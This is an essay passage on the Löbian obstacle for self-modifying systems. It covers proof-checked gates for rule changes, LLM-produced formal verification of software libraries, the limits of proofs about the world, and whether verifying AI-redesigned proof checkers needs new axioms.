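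Her main example is a tower of interpreters, which are programs that run other programs. Each interpreter runs the one below it, and a program can change the rules by which the interpreter above runs it. The gate requires a proof that the change is a conservative extension, meaning that whatever worked before still gives the same result. The proof is written in Lean and checked by Lean's kernel, the small program at its core.

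One proposal changes what happens when a program uses a number as if it were a function, so that the number multiplies whatever follows it. Another doubles every numerical result:

| Expression | Original rules | Numbers multiply | Results doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| (+ 1 2) | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| (2 3 4) | error | 24 | error |

The multiplication rule gives meaning to expressions that had none and changes nothing else, so the gate accepts it. The doubling rule changes the value of 1 + 2 from 3 to 6, so there is no proof that it is a conservative extension, and the gate rejects it.

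If each change extends the previous system conservatively, the result still extends the original, so old programs keep working however many changes the gate admits. This is a much more modest claim than the Gödel machine's, since nobody has to prove that a change is useful. The gate does little to constrain new behaviour. Starting from the original rules, it would also admit a change that made (2 3 4) equal to 9.

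Amin's example shows how a system can avoid the obstacle, although she doesn't discuss Löb's theorem. Inside Lean, each admitted change is bundled with its proof, so it follows that the change is a conservative extension. Lean doesn't have to show that its own kernel is reliable, because the people who use the system assume that from outside.

The obstacle could return because the tower lets a program change a gate's policy, subject to the gate one level up. Suppose the new policy admits any change submitted with the text of a valid Lean proof that it is a conservative extension, and the upper gate requires a Lean proof that this policy admits only conservative extensions. That proof would have to show, for every possible change, that if Lean proves the change is a conservative extension, then it is one. By Löb's theorem, Lean can't prove this in general. The upper gate could use a stronger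 theory, as AI(7) does to accept AI(6). It could also check only that the new policy requires valid proofs, but this doesn't guarantee inside Lean that the admitted changes are harmless. Amin lists the proof theory of repeated reflection among her open questions.

### What a proof costs now

Until recently, formal proofs about real software were too expensive for most uses. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, which took 20 person-years to verify. Working with the company Theorem, Anthropic used its model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

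The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of unusual inputs to see if it crashes. Claude proved that no input under 64 megabytes would cause a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check at any of 239 test entry points, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains. There are more than 2 to the power 500 million such inputs, so no amount of testing could cover them all. The kernel of Rocq, another proof assistant, checked the proofs. The project took a few weeks.

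The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 per instruction. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including one in the widely used library libexpat.

The comparison with seL4 somewhat overstates how far the cost has fallen, because the seL4 team proved that the system does what its specification requires, not just that it doesn't crash. But Claude can prove claims of that kind too. OpenNET reports that Claude proved the Linux kernel's version of the zlib compression method follows the published standard.

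Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that language models are well suited to writing proofs because their mistakes do no harm. If a model writes nonsense, the proof checker rejects it and the model tries again. A program that accepts new code only with a checked proof would once have needed a team of specialists for every change, but language models are making it affordable. The proofs about the 123 libraries don't run into the Löbian obstacle, since a compression library doesn't act on proofs of its own.

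### The gap between the proof and the world

A checked proof covers only its own model and specification. For example, a compression library can satisfy a no-crash property and still return a different photograph from the one it compressed. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is deciding what to prove and which assumptions to make. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about formal verification but points out that verified systems can still have bugs.

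In Anthropic's project, the model was a program running by itself on one type of processor, with a fixed amount of memory and a simplified version of Linux. The conclusion may not hold on a different processor or if real Linux behaves differently from the model.

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) objects more broadly to agents that act only on proof. An agent can prove theorems of pure mathematics without knowing anything about the world, but to prove that an action will fill a tank, it needs assumptions about the tank. Its observations support those assumptions only if it also assumes that its memory is reliable and that various observations had particular probabilities to begin with. Hibbard concludes that "logical certainty is an illusion" and that such proofs are no more reliable than statistical calculations.

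The Gödel machine's optimality theorem assumes that the machine's theory is consistent, but a single hardware fault can make it inconsistent. The machine can read its memory and add the contents to a proof as a theorem. Suppose a cosmic ray changes a 0 to a 1. The machine can then prove that the memory holds a 1, because it has read it, and that the memory holds a 0, because this follows from the axioms about the hardware and the earlier contents. Since the theory now contains a contradiction, a proof exists for every rewrite.

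Hibbard is right that a conclusion about the world is no more certain than the assumptions behind it, but he goes too far in treating proof and statistics as equally reliable. A statistical estimate also depends on assumptions about the world, and it can be wrong by chance even when they are all true. A proof removes the error due to chance. How much confidence this adds depends on the subject. Engineers know very well how a processor adds two numbers, so a proof about a program adds a lot. Nobody has equally good axioms for how people will react to a new product, so a proof about that would be only as good as a guess.

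### Does the obstacle matter in practice?

Hibbard also thought that agents could avoid the Löbian obstacle by reasoning only about finite sets. He estimated that the universe can hold at most 10¹²⁴ bits of information over the next trillion years, so a theory with a finite number of objects should be enough. If the only objects are 0, 1 and 2, for example, a claim about every x amounts to three claims, one for each object. A calculation can settle every sentence in such a finite theory, and the theory is consistent.

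But a list of all possible states of the universe could have 2 to the power 10¹²⁴ entries. Hibbard accepts that a real agent would have to look for ordinary proofs instead, and might not find them. A parent would then be in much the same position as AI(7), whose search was also finite. The parent would need a short argument that it can trust all its child's proofs. If its theory can reason about proofs in the usual way, the bounded version of Löb's theorem is an obstacle to finding one.

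One reviewer of the HOL paper thought the obstacle was probably no problem for agents that use probabilities and judge their own reliability by the kind of evidence people use, but still saw a real gap in our understanding of how to apply proof to such systems. Another expected future AI systems to rely on rules of thumb and to use logic only where it helps. This reviewer also suggested two easy ways around the obstacle. The designers could add enough levels of trust for any finite number of generations, or let the agent improve some of its parts while the others stay fixed.

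Soares agreed that practical systems will almost certainly not be based on logic, and that sound probabilistic reasoning would probably avoid the problem. But he argued that a rule of thumb that approximates an unworkable method will probably not work well either, and that self-reference causes trouble outside logic too. He said that MIRI had tried dividing the agent into parts, without success. A finite number of levels does help, but he thought the obstacle was a symptom of a deeper gap in theories of reasoning, which a large supply of levels would only hide. He thought the real disagreement was about how hard it is to make a very capable AI system safe without understanding how it reasons.

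Since then, the obstacle hasn't held up any of these systems, which supports the sceptics. The systems avoid it because the program that makes the final check stays the same, whether that is an outer program that runs tests or the kernel of Lean or Rocq.

The obstacle would matter more if AI systems began to redesign the proof checkers. Before replacing a kernel, we could require a proof that the new one accepts nothing the old one would reject. This doesn't require using the old kernel to prove its own soundness, but it prevents the new one from using stronger axioms. We could instead require a proof, checked by the old kernel, that everything the new one accepts is true. If the new kernel is as strong as the old one, that proof needs an extra assumption, such as Fallenstein and Kumar's assumption that an enormous set exists. People could examine one such assumption every few years, but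 they couldn't examine a new one for each of a billion rewrites.
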